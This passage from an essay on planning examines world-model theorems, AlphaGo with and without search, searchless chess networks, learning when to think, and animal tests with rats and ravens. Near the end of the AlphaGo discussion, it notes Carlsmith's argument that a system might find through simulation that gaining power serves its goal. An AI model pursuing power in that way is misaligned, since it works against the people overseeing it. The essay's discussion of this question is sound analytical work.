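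The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth *n*, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any agent could achieve, where δ is its failure rate. The proof uses only a small set of these goals.

To see how the proof works, suppose that the exits lead back to S and that the robot's wheels slip, so that turning left takes it into room A only 70% of the time. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure offers the robot a choice of two goals:

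- Beep now, and then enter room A on at most *k* of ten left turns.
- Flash a light now, and then enter room A on more than *k* of ten left turns.

The robot's first action shows which goal it treats as easier. If *k* is 6, the goal that starts with a beep has a 35% chance of success and the one that starts with a flash has 65%, so the best possible robot flashes. If *k* is 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it beeps. The experimenter raises *k* from zero until the robot switches to beeping at 7, then estimates the probability as (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. With a hundred turns, the robot switches at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. The experimenter can recover the whole transition function from the robot's choices by repeating this for every action and every pair of states.

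A less competent robot blurs the estimate. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may pick the harder goal whenever that goal is at least half as likely to succeed as the easier one. It could then switch anywhere from 6 to 8, which gives estimates from 0.55 to 0.75. For a true probability *p*, the general bound is

error ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the slippery turn, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of depth 101 has an error of at most 0.07. A robot with a failure rate of 0.9 on goals of depth 901 has the same bound. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have an accurate model if it sometimes succeeds at very long tasks. The bound is weakest for rare events, relative to their probability, and an imperfect agent need not have learned about them at all.

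Richens and colleagues also prove that the theorem does not hold for agents with only one-step goals. If the robot only has to be in room A at the next step, it needs to know that left is more likely to work than right, but not whether left works 70% or 99% of the time. We can't even infer from its choices that left is better, because the same choices would be correct in a world where every action has the same effects and all actions are therefore tied for best. In such a world, the probability of reaching room A could be anything from 0 to 1.

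The theorem improves on the more famous good regulator theorem of 1970, which is often taken to show that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the 1970 theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller follows a deterministic rule. That rule could assign the same action to every state, in which case it would hardly be a model of the system.

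Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals built from up to 50 attempts, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. This was encouraging because every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. But the researchers had given every agent an explicit world model and a procedure for planning with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can extract an existing model, but it did not test whether an agent built without one develops one.

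### Weaker assumptions and smaller models

Several papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half, and to agents that cannot see which state they are in. It also uses simpler goals that offer a choice between only two sequences.

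The extension to hidden states is surprising, because an agent that can't see the state of its world might never know where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof require very little of the agent. It only has to reason about its first action, by calculating which outcome is more likely. After that it can move at random and will eventually make all the required attempts, since nothing penalises it for taking its time. He suggests that the result might fail if the agent had to hurry. The result also fails in some worlds if the goals concern what the agent observes, because an agent that always observes the same thing can be optimal without knowing anything about its world.

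In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes that an agent is competent on average instead of at every goal, and separates what the agent must represent from what an outsider can recover. Suppose the robot hears at S that exit A2 has dropped to 1 point. The room looks the same, but the best bet about what a left turn will earn has reversed. A robot that bets well in both situations must distinguish them internally. An outsider who sees only single bets still can't recover its exact forecasts, because the robot would bet the same way on an event with a 60% chance as on one with a 90% chance. Offering it the same bet against lotteries with different odds would reveal the difference. Nayebi also stresses that tasks force an agent to make only the distinctions they test.

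Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no realistic agent is competent everywhere. They prove that a non-optimal policy that depends only on the present state will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 on some deep enough goal. They instead certify one transition at a time. An online shopping agent has to be right about what happens when it logs in or submits an order, but it can succeed with a completely wrong model of pages it never needs. Their procedure takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can check an agent's model but cannot learn how an unknown world works. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that agents that reliably achieve a limited set of intended outcomes encode a partial world model.

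These results fit the earlier cases. MuZero's model leaves out whatever doesn't affect reward, and a capable agent may likewise lack a model of whatever doesn't affect its tasks.

### Information that nobody consults

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A lookup table shows the difference. For the slippery turn, a table could list "flash" for every *k* from 0 to 6 and "beep" for every *k* from 7 to 10. An experimenter could find where the answers switch and recover the estimate of 0.65. But when the robot looks up its answer for *k* = 6, it reads one entry and acts on it. Recovering the estimate requires comparing entries, which the robot never does. A large enough table of this kind could satisfy all the theorem's assumptions.

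Much simpler policies carry information too. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that an optimal policy for a single reward function contains *n* log *m* bits of information about its environment, where *n* is the number of states and *m* the number of actions. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, the policy is a list of 20 instructions that contains no forecasts, but someone who knew nothing about the world could learn about 46 bits from it.

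*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes the stronger theorem about internal structure that some researchers hope for. It would show that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a narrow range of outcomes very probably contains both a world model and a search process. Nobody had proved it when the post appeared, and the table shows why the theorem of Richens and colleagues falls short of it.

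To fill the prediction role, something in the system must represent what would follow from the option being considered, and the system's evaluation of that option must depend on it. If an engineer altered only that part, so that it predicted 1 point for the left turn instead of 8, the planner at S would turn right. The successor representation passes this test, as does a replayed memory while the robot is rehearsing it. The table fails because it contains no prediction to alter. An engineer could change "left" to "right" in the table, but that would change the choice itself.

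The information a planner uses doesn't have to be true. A traveller with an outdated map is still planning her route, even if the road she chooses no longer exists. A process can therefore plan without being competent, or be competent without planning, like a table that is right about everything but predicts nothing. Richens and colleagues partly allow for this, because their method recovers the agent's own model, including its mistakes, if one assumes that the agent is nearly optimal by the standards of that model rather than in the real world.

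A system can also use its model for some decisions and ignore it for others. A delivery robot might simulate several routes to a new address but follow a stored instruction on its daily round. It has the same complete model on both trips, but it predicts where its turns will lead only on the trip to the new address.

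## Must a planner search, and must more thinking improve its decision?

A delivery robot that uses its world model to reach a new address might forecast a dozen routes or only one, and it might think for a second or for an hour. People and chess programs usually consider several possibilities and choose better with more time. Both features are so typical of planning that some writers require them. The definitions from cybernetics require a planner to consider several courses of action. One side in a dispute about AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go, counts a process as planning only if more thinking can improve its decision.

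### One candidate, many versions

The Propose, Promote, Act analysis calls a process with only one proposal a reaction. *Deliberation Everywhere*, a companion essay, therefore classes each step of gradient descent as a reaction, like the switching of a thermostat. Gradient descent lowers an error score through repeated small changes. Each step computes the one change that would reduce the score fastest and applies it without weighing any other. The essay treats the Newton–Raphson method, a faster relative of gradient descent, the same way.

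Some methods that engineers call planning do not need to compare two finished plans. In gradient-based trajectory optimisation, a program starts with one complete course of movement and uses a model to predict where it leads. It then calculates how small changes to each movement would alter the result, and adjusts all the movements together. A diffusion planner starts with random numbers that represent a course of movement, and a trained network removes the randomness over many passes until a sensible course remains.

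Suppose a robot has to throw a ball into a bucket 10 metres away. In its model, a ball thrown at *v* metres per second lands *v*²/10 metres away. The robot first considers 8 metres per second, which would land the ball at 6.4 metres, 3.6 metres short. Around that speed, each extra metre per second adds about 1.6 metres, so the robot raises the speed by 3.6 / 1.6 = 2.25. At 10.25 metres per second, the ball would land at 10.5 metres. One more correction brings both the speed and the landing point to almost exactly 10, and the robot throws.

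Each correction on its own is a reaction, because the robot computes one change and makes it. But over the whole process, the robot rejected two throws it could have made, because of where its model predicted they would land. Those throws were options, even though the robot never ranked them in a list. Both descriptions fit the analysis, in which a deliberation takes place over one "moment" whose length depends on the system. The robot only reacts if a moment ends with each change to a number, but it deliberates if the moment lasts until the throw.

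Successive versions count as alternatives only if the planner goes through them before acting. A walker in fog who always takes the steepest step downhill uses much the same arithmetic, but every step moves her, so she never rejects one. A robot that calculated the speed directly, as the square root of ten times the distance, would throw just as well but would also have no alternatives to reject.

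Building a plan backward from the goal can also produce a single candidate. In the hall outside the locked study, only one action supplies each missing fact, so backward search never chooses between plans. It would still reject its only plan if the key were not on the floor. *Deliberation Everywhere* draws a comparison with parliaments, where a vote on a single motion still involves two proposals, to pass it or not. A planner that can reject its only plan likewise chooses whether to act on it. This makes the position of Gulz, who accepts a single set of instructions, much closer to that of Arbib and Krippendorff, who ask for several.

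Revising a single candidate can miss a better plan. Suppose a wall blocks the robot's way, with a short route round the right end and a long one round the left. If the first candidate goes left, revision will make it smoother but leave it on the left, because every small shift towards the right runs into the wall. A program that compared separate candidates could find the shorter route, so engineers often start from several different guesses. Search makes a planner less likely to end up with a poor plan, but a process can plan without it.

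### Tree search as a model of people

Psychologists nevertheless usually model human planning as tree search, which Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues describe as the dominant framework in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (2026). It works like the forward search of symbolic AI, with each possible action as a branch. Someone with three options at each of ten steps faces 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, far too many to imagine one by one.

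Experiments suggest that people limit their search in several ways. They abandon branches that look unpromising, even in tasks where the best route begins with a large loss. When they had to trace a rewarding path through a moving lattice of discs, they looked fewer steps ahead rather than calculate less precisely. In a model called plan-until-habit, people simulate a few steps and then use values stored from past experience for everything beyond. Such a person plans the first few steps and after that resembles the learner in the two rooms.

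One of the most detailed models describes how people play 4-in-a-row, a relative of noughts and crosses played on a 4-by-9 board. The model scores positions by counting patterns that could become a winning line. It repeatedly extends the most promising sequence of moves, prunes weak branches and sometimes overlooks a pattern. Researchers fitted it to people's moves and found that experts looked further ahead than novices and overlooked fewer patterns.

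Even if a tree-search model fits people's choices well, that does not establish that people search a tree. Kuperwajs and colleagues point out that nobody can observe planning directly. Researchers mostly infer it from choices, and a different process might produce the same ones. Kuperwajs and colleagues accept that some tasks may require planning but not tree search. They also describe a continuum from step-by-step simulation to the successor representation, which forecasts all future visits to states at once.

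Chess is the oldest test case, but no theory yet specifies step by step what players do. In some experiments, time pressure and having to count backwards hurt experts' play more than novices', which suggests that experts depend more on search. Other studies found no difference in how the two groups search. One compromise view is that novices become experts by searching deeper, but experts then become grandmasters through better pattern recognition rather than deeper search.

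### AlphaGo with and without its search

The dispute about thinking time arose in the reviews of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Carlsmith told one reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, that a feedforward network could presumably do whatever people do when they plan a trip. A feedforward network passes information through its layers once, from input to output. Garfinkel disagreed and asked him to compare AlphaGo with and without its tree search.

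AlphaGo's search simulates what different moves would lead to and uses the results to choose one. Without the search, the network takes in the board and outputs a move. Garfinkel saw no clear sense in which the network alone was planning. A person playing chess may start with an obvious move, then imagine games she has never played and find better and better moves without any further learning, but the network alone can't spend more time thinking about a turn.

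Carlsmith answered that he and Garfinkel were using the word "planning" differently. On Carlsmith's looser reading, a system plans if it runs something like a simulation that helps, in the right way, to determine its output. He took Garfinkel's stricter reading to also require that the simulations change the system's overall policy for the better. Carlsmith suggested testing this by giving the system the same problem twice. A planner in the strict sense could do better the second time because of the simulations it ran the first time. He granted that people usually plan in both senses, since planning for a problem yesterday generally helps with it today.

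AlphaGo's method is called Monte Carlo tree search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the version in AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. For any position, the network supplies a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Each simulation works down the tree, favouring moves with a high average value and giving a bonus to probable moves that the search has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, it gets the network's estimate and includes this in the average value of every move that led there. The more often the search visits a move, the more likely AlphaGo Zero is to play it.

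A simplified version for the two rooms shows what the search adds. Suppose a network values room A at 4 and room B at 4.5, the averages of their exits. On its own, it turns right. A search of the left turn might spend its first visit on the estimate of 4, its second on the exit worth nothing and the next eight on the exit worth 8:

(4 + 0 + 8 × 8) / 10 = 6.8

The right turn can never average more than 5, so the robot goes left. If all the later visits also go to the good exit, the average for left reaches 7.88 after 100 visits. The decision has improved, although the network has not changed.

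Published ratings show how much difference this makes. A 200-point Elo lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a chess tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on similar ideas. They tried two ways of playing with each network alone, and the table gives the stronger one.

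| Program | Network alone | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,992 | 2,470 | 478 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,418 | 2,858 | 440 |

The Go and chess ratings are on different scales, and the chess programs ran only 400 simulations per move. Within Go, the gain is large. If the usual rating formula holds across so wide a gap, AlphaGo Zero's network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games.

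The network was still a strong player. It was rated 3,055, just behind the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) had already reported that an earlier network, using no search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. A program that explicitly looks ahead can therefore lose to one that doesn't, so playing strength alone is a poor guide to whether a program is planning.

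Garfinkel admired AlphaGo's ability to use extra time within a single turn, which Carlsmith's test of repeating a problem does not quite capture. Suppose the finished program meets the same position in two games and has five seconds each time. It will do no better in the second game, because it doesn't keep the results of its search. By Carlsmith's test it fails to plan in the strict sense, though Garfinkel considered it a clear case of a planner. Carlsmith himself noted that his distinction is largely separate from whether a system can be improved by turning up one setting, such as search depth.

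AlphaGo Zero did pass the repeated test during training. After its searches, Silver and colleagues adjusted the network so that its immediate choices came closer to the search's choices, which were usually much stronger. The improved network then made the next search stronger. Used this way, the search was a form of background planning.

### How much look-ahead fits into one pass?

Garfinkel accepted that a forward pass might in principle carry out something equivalent to a search, but he doubted that AlphaGo's network did. Planning tends to take many steps in sequence, and a network can perform only as many as its layers allow. He thought that eight layers would be nowhere near enough and that a feedforward planner might need a huge number. One commenter agreed that eight layers were too few, adding that people ponder for seconds or minutes at roughly 100 sequential steps per second, or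 about 6,000 a minute.

The networks in question were deeper than that. The original AlphaGo chose moves with a network of 13 layers, and the final AlphaGo Zero network had 40 blocks of layers. The human figure also depends on what counts as a step. Kuperwajs and colleagues report brain recordings in which people simulated a task at about 800 milliseconds per state, or 75 states a minute. They also report much faster sequences, with 40 to 200 milliseconds between states. Imagining one state no doubt takes many neural steps, but a minute of deliberate thought may still cover few states.

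A network's depth limits how many steps can depend on one another, but not how many options it can consider at once. Suppose the robot faces ten forks in a row, with two ways at each, leading to 1,024 exits. A program that checks one route at a time needs 1,024 forecasts. A wide enough network could represent all the exits together, compare them in 512 pairs, compare the winners in 256 pairs, and so on, finding the best exit in ten rounds. But each further fork doubles the width the network needs, so this method soon becomes impractical without some way of ignoring poor options.

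Another commenter thought that Garfinkel had overestimated the depth a network would need. Search gains much of its benefit from the first few positions it examines, and a network can get more steps by running the same layers repeatedly. The Sokoban network reuses its layers like this, so researchers could test whether extra thinking time helps it. Another suggestion was that as networks grew and were trained for longer, they would eventually learn to simulate moves because this would be the simplest way to score well. Garfinkel was unsure that adding layers would tend to produce this.

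These arguments concern what a forward pass could do, so they can't establish what a particular network does. To find that out, researchers have to examine the network's internal activity. By doing this, they have found evidence of look-ahead in at least one chess network.

### Chess without looking ahead

Amortised planning means training a system to give immediately the answers that a slower planning process would have reached. Ruoss and colleagues tested this on a large scale in a paper that first appeared in February 2024 as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. That title stressed the absence of search, but when they published the paper later that year, they put "amortized planning" in the title, describing the same approach as a kind of planning.

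"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" used Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, to evaluate every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken a single machine about 24 years. The paper then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the estimates. The largest had 270 million adjustable numbers. To play, the program scores each legal move, typically about 30, and picks the one with the highest score. The program does compare options, so "without search" means without looking ahead through a tree of moves.

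In fast games on the website Lichess, the network earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people, but only 2,299 against other programs. An early critique, *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*, doubted the claim about the network's strength, but later added that unpublished results from the researchers had confirmed the claim. Ruoss and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap between the two ratings. People often resign in lost positions, while programs play on. People and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

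The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves, while AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%. Only about 1.3% of the starting positions had appeared in the training data, so the network was not just recalling answers. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that it had learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a network can learn to predict the results of a search without carrying out similar steps, just as a person may learn to predict rain from the look of the sky without simulating the atmosphere.

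The program receives only the current board, so it can't tell that a move will repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. It can also fail to finish a game that it has practically won. During training, every forced checkmate counted as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. The program might therefore start on one winning line, switch to another on the next move and make no progress. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by using Stockfish, which does search, whenever the program's five best moves all scored above 99%. Their searchless program thus relied on search to finish its games. Committing to a plan in Bratman's sense would be a different remedy, because the player would stay with the line it had chosen.

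A smaller experiment separates the roles more clearly. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks to do three different jobs:

| What the network learned | How the program chose a move | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's preferred move | Took the likeliest move | 65.7% |
| The value of a position | Used the rules to make each move, then scored the new position | 77.5% |
| The value of a move in a position | Scored each move directly | 83.3% |

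The program that scored positions had an explicit world model, because it used the rules of chess to predict which position each move would produce. By Geffner's definition, it planned one move ahead. The program that scored moves directly did better without this explicit prediction, mostly because each position supplied about 29 times as many training examples.

Among networks of equal size, increasing the number of layers from eight to 16 raised the share of puzzles solved from 79.5% to 81.3%, but with 32 layers it fell back to 79.5%. This pattern would make sense if the network used its layers for a few steps of look-ahead, but extra layers also help with many tasks that involve no look-ahead. The best network remained about 400 rating points below Stockfish, the engine it was trained to imitate. ChessFormer, a transformer from the Leela Chess Zero project with features designed for chess,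 has since outperformed the networks of Ruoss and colleagues at a similar size while using less computation.

On the strict reading, the searchless program doesn't plan while it plays, since no setting gives it more time to think and it retains nothing from a game. On the loose reading, the answer depends on whether the network represents the consequences of moves when computing its scores, which its games can't show. Stockfish's planning certainly contributed to the moves, as a programmer's planning contributes to a table of instructions, but it took place before the training.

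### Learning when to think

People adjust how long they think. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 12 million online chess games, which found that players spent longer on positions where extra calculation would improve their choice more. This tendency was stronger in better players. Most search programs don't make this adjustment, and their designers let them search for as long as time permits.

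Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, studied how a program could learn this for itself. In their mathematical model, a thought Markov decision process, the agent can act on the world or take a "thought action", which changes only its internal state. A thought earns no reward and moves nothing in the world, but it can change what the agent does next. It also delays any reward, so it pays only if

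γ × value after the thought > value of the best action now

where γ is the discount for waiting one step. Suppose γ is 0.9 and acting now is worth 0.60. A thought that raises the value to 0.70 is worth 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63, so the agent should think. If a second thought would raise it only to 0.75, that is worth 0.675, which is less than 0.70, so the agent should now act.

Hanna and Corrado prove that an agent with the best possible policy never thinks, because it could always take the right action a step sooner. Thinking helps only while the policy is imperfect. In their example, an agent walks along a row of ten places. In one thought state it walks away from the goal, and in another it walks towards the goal. After one round of training, it switches to the second state and then walks to the goal. After four rounds it switches only when the goal is far away, and after ten it walks to the goal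 without switching. The policy has learned to do what it used to need the thought for, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the results of its searches.

This kind of thought involves no prediction. Hanna and Corrado compare it to decision-time planning because both improve the decision at hand, but their model does not include look-ahead. They also trained a transformer to move around a 5 by 5 grid, where the letter A was paired with trips to one corner and B with trips to the opposite one. When they rewarded it for visiting both corners in order, it learned to output an A, go to the first corner, output a B and go to the second. Each letter guided the agent's later steps, as an intention would, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the agent predicted where a letter would lead.

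They also tested 11 language models on adding five four-digit numbers. With no intermediate steps, none got more than 7.2% right. When the researchers wrote the correct partial sums into the question, leaving only one addition to do, the scores ranged from 28.5% to 96.1%. The result shows that such text helps a model to answer, and that a model which learned to write it would benefit, but it doesn't show how well these models would write it themselves.

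Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, trained language models to decide when to forecast. At each turn, a part of the model's reasoning called the configurator decides whether to make a new plan, continue an old one or simply act. A new plan describes the current state, a proposed action and the expected next state, and may continue for several steps. The language model serves as its own world model. It learned first from examples of this format, then by trial and error on mathematics, science, data analysis and web research.

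In the larger of their two models, trial and error made the average plan 22.8% longer but raised the share of turns with a plan by only 2 percentage points. For web research, where results are hard to predict, the researchers had limited the plans in the training examples to two steps. Keeping plans short is sensible for any planner whose predictions are unreliable, because each forecast depends on the ones before it.

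The comparison with ordinary written reasoning shows that longer thinking can stop helping. An 8-billion-parameter model that reasoned without a configurator wrote more and more during training, but its accuracy peaked halfway through and then fell. By the end, it was reaching its length limit in 22.4% of cases. A model built on the same base with the configurator used 34% fewer words and word fragments and scored 56.2%, compared with 47.6% for the model without it. The model with the configurator was also first trained on worked examples, which may account for some of its lead.

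The evidence that explicit forecasts were responsible is weaker. In a test of the larger model before trial and error, replacing the structured forecasts with ordinary text lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 65.2%, a difference that could easily be chance over 990 runs. Removing the free-form reasoning lowered accuracy to 46.8%. So a section labelled as a plan may contribute less than the reasoning around it. Prediction may still have been necessary, because the ordinary text may have contained forecasts of its own.

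### A necessary role and two further abilities

Once the planner in the two rooms has checked its four routes, another hour would not improve its choice, and it will do the same work in the same way tomorrow. If its hardware evaluated all four routes at once, letting it run longer would never improve its choice, but it would still choose left because of its forecasts. Requiring extra time to improve the choice would make planning depend on whether the calculations happen one after another, which is a fact about architecture.

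More thinking can also make a planner's decision worse. The robot's network valued room A at 4 and room B at 4.5, so the robot first chose to turn right. A search using a payoff of 8 for the good exit then changed its choice to left. If that payoff had dropped to 1 without anyone telling the robot, turning right would have earned 5 points and turning left only 1. The robot would still have been planning, like the traveller with the outdated map.

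Hanna and Corrado's agent, by contrast, improves its decisions by thinking but forecasts nothing. If such improvement were enough for planning, this agent would be a planner. Carlsmith's version of the strict reading avoids this result only because it also requires simulations.

| System | Predictions affect the choice | Extra time can improve the choice | Thinking improves later attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
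| Planner in the two rooms | Yes | No, after four routes | No |
| AlphaGo with search | Yes | Yes | Not in a new game |
| AlphaGo Zero in training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Searchless chess network | Its moves can't show this | No | No |

Carlsmith's loose reading describes a role that every planner needs, provided we spell out what he means by "in the right way". A simulation might affect a robot's behaviour by overheating its processor and making it stop, but it counts as planning only if it affects behaviour through the roles of evaluation and guidance. Using extra time well and keeping the benefit for the next occasion are two further abilities.

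Search and improvement through more thinking can both matter a great deal. Carlsmith agreed that a system that improves its policy by thinking, without new data, is more likely to behave in unexpected ways. But his argument about power-seeking needs only the loose kind of planning. A system that kept nothing from one decision to the next could still find, in a single simulation, that gaining power would serve its goal.

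## Can behaviour alone show that a system plans?

Psychologists test animals and people much as the announcement tested the three controllers in the two rooms. They change something relevant to a choice, give the subject no chance to learn the effect by choosing again, and see whether the subject's choice changes.

### Rats and spoiled food

The classic version of this method is outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981), hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received a second kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. Finally, they returned the rats to the lever but delivered no food (an extinction test). The rats that now disliked the earned food pressed less than the others.

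Both groups had learned aversions, which a later test confirmed were about equally strong, so feeling ill cannot explain the difference. The rats also could not have learned during the test that pressing now brought something unpleasant, because pressing brought nothing. A rat that had stored only a value for pressing, like the learner in the two rooms, would have pressed as much as before, so these rats must have stored something about which food the lever produced.

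The devaluation test must be run without food. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with and without an aversion to sugar pellets pressed equally often in extinction, when pressing earned no pellets. Once the pellets returned, the rats with the aversion pressed less, so a researcher who ran only this second test would have missed the habit. The amount of training also matters. According to *Investigating habits*, rats press less after devaluation if they have not trained far beyond first learning the task. With extensive training, the same action can become insensitive to devaluation, so the test result for the same rat and lever may change from month to month.

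A rat can also fail the test for a reason unrelated to prediction. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) taught 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Immediately after a session with sugar, half the rats received an injection that made them ill. The other half received it six hours later, too late to put rats off the sugar. In an extinction test the next day, the rats that had been injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first action just as much.

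In a second experiment, Balleine and colleagues let some of the rats taste the sugar again before the test, and these rats did cut back on the first action. The researchers think a rat has to taste the sugar again to find out that it no longer likes it. Until then, the rat may correctly expect sugar and still rate it as good, so its failure to cut back on the first action doesn't show that it looked only one step ahead. Balleine and colleagues attribute the immediate drop in the second action to a Pavlovian process, in which signals close to a reward affect behaviour directly. A drop in the action nearest the reward is therefore weaker evidence of a forecast than it looks.

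An animal could also pass the test with a successor representation, without any step-by-step simulation.

### The two-step task

A devaluation test can be used only once on each animal. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that tests the same ability on every trial. Their 17 participants each made 201 pairs of choices. The first choice in each pair was between two options, A and B. Option A led to one screen, say a green one, 70% of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, while B did the reverse. Each screen offered two further options, each with its own chance of winning money, and these chances changed gradually throughout the experiment.

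The informative trials are the ones that take an unusual route. Suppose a participant chooses A, lands on the blue screen against the odds, and wins. Someone who repeats whatever has paid off will choose A again. Someone who uses the layout of the task will switch to B, because B is the usual way to the blue screen. If both screens started with a value of 0.5 and the win raised blue to 0.75, the calculation is:

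value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The participants used both strategies. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether they had arrived by the common or the rare route. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixes the two strategies, the median participant's choices were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. Individuals varied a great deal, and the estimated effect of the route was in the model-based direction for only 10 of the 17 participants.

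Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, then used simulations to find out what else could produce this signature. They found that planning brought almost no advantage in the original task. A simulated planner won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8%, compared with 50% for choosing at random. People who have been told how the task works plan anyway, but animals tend to give up complicated strategies that bring no extra reward. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a simpler version in which planning helped more. Each screen had a single option, the common route came up 80% of the time, and one screen gave a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, with these probabilities swapping every 50 trials. In this version, the planner won 64.9% of the time and the learner 59.4%.

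In this version, even the simple learner appeared to take the route into account. It was more likely to repeat a choice it already strongly preferred, and its strong preferences were usually correct. Correct choices led more often to a win by the common route or a loss by the rare one, so the route predicted the learner's next choice without influencing it. Adding a term to the analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices removed this false sign of planning.

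A second imitation survives that correction. It treats the last result as a cue and follows four fixed rules:

| Last result | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Win on green | A |
| Loss on green | B |
| Win on blue | B |
| Loss on blue | A |

After an unlucky route and a win on blue, these rules give B, as the planner's calculation does. They contain no forecast, and a well-trained animal could acquire them as an ordinary habit. Researchers can still detect the strategy by checking whether earlier trials affect the choice, because the rules depend only on the most recent trial, while a planner's values build up over many.

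The most convincing imitation uses recent wins and losses to estimate which screen is currently most likely to give a win, and always responds to the same estimate with the same choice. It won about as often as the planner, and its choices depended on earlier trials in much the same way. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting models to the choices, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, whereas a person in the original experiment completes about 200 trials.

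Whether this last strategy is planning depends on whether it fills the prediction role. The strategy represents the current state of the world, which Akam and colleagues accept is a kind of world model, but it never represents what choosing A would lead to.

They doubt that the people in the original studies behaved like this, since those participants knew the structure of the task and had too little practice to learn the shortcut. The danger is greater with heavily trained animals, and perhaps with heavily trained people. After much extra practice, people keep producing the model-based pattern even while doing a demanding second task, which could happen if a fixed rule had replaced the forecast.

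One remedy is to change the routes as well as the rewards. The task in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* sometimes reverses which screen each first choice usually leads to. A win on green then no longer favours A in the long run, so the four rules stop working, while a planner that keeps track of the routes can adjust. This makes planning harder to imitate, but a strategy with fixed responses could still work if it distinguished four situations instead of two, one for each combination of lucky screen and current routes.

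### Ravens that save tools

The choices in these tasks take seconds. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested whether ravens would prepare for an event hours away. Ravens don't habitually use tools and nobody has seen them barter in the wild, so success would be hard to explain as an instinct like hiding food.

Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each of two tasks. In one, they learned to use a particular stone to get food out of an apparatus. In the other, they learned to exchange a token for food with a person. They could also learn that certain other objects were useless. The experimenters then let each bird see the baited apparatus, or the person asking for the token, when the bird had no stone or token to use. An hour later, in a different place, someone let the bird choose from a tray holding the useful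 object and three useless ones. The apparatus or the person came back 15 minutes after the choice.

The ravens chose and used the stone in about 11 of 14 trials on average. In the bartering task they picked the token 143 times out of 144 and later exchanged about 78% of the tokens they had picked. When the delay grew to 17 hours, they succeeded in about 89% of trials with the stone and 96% with the token. In another experiment the tray also held a small piece of food that they could eat immediately. They passed up this food for the stone in about 74% of trials and for the token in about 73%. When the larger reward was available immediately, they passed up the small piece in every trial.

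Kabadayi and Osvath rely most on the first trials. In all eight first trials across the two tasks, the bird picked the useful object. Independent guesses among four objects would produce this result about once in 65,000 attempts. The birds had not yet experienced the result of choosing from a tray, so the researchers conclude that habit cannot explain their choices. They also argue that the birds took the delay into account, because a stone that was attractive in itself should have been equally attractive whether the reward came soon or late.

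The ravens had, however, already earned food with the stone during training. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, asked whether this was enough. His model has two kinds of memory, one for the value of doing something in response to an object or situation, and one for the value of the object or situation itself. After each step, the value *v* of the action changes by

Δ*v* = α(*u* + *w* − *v*)

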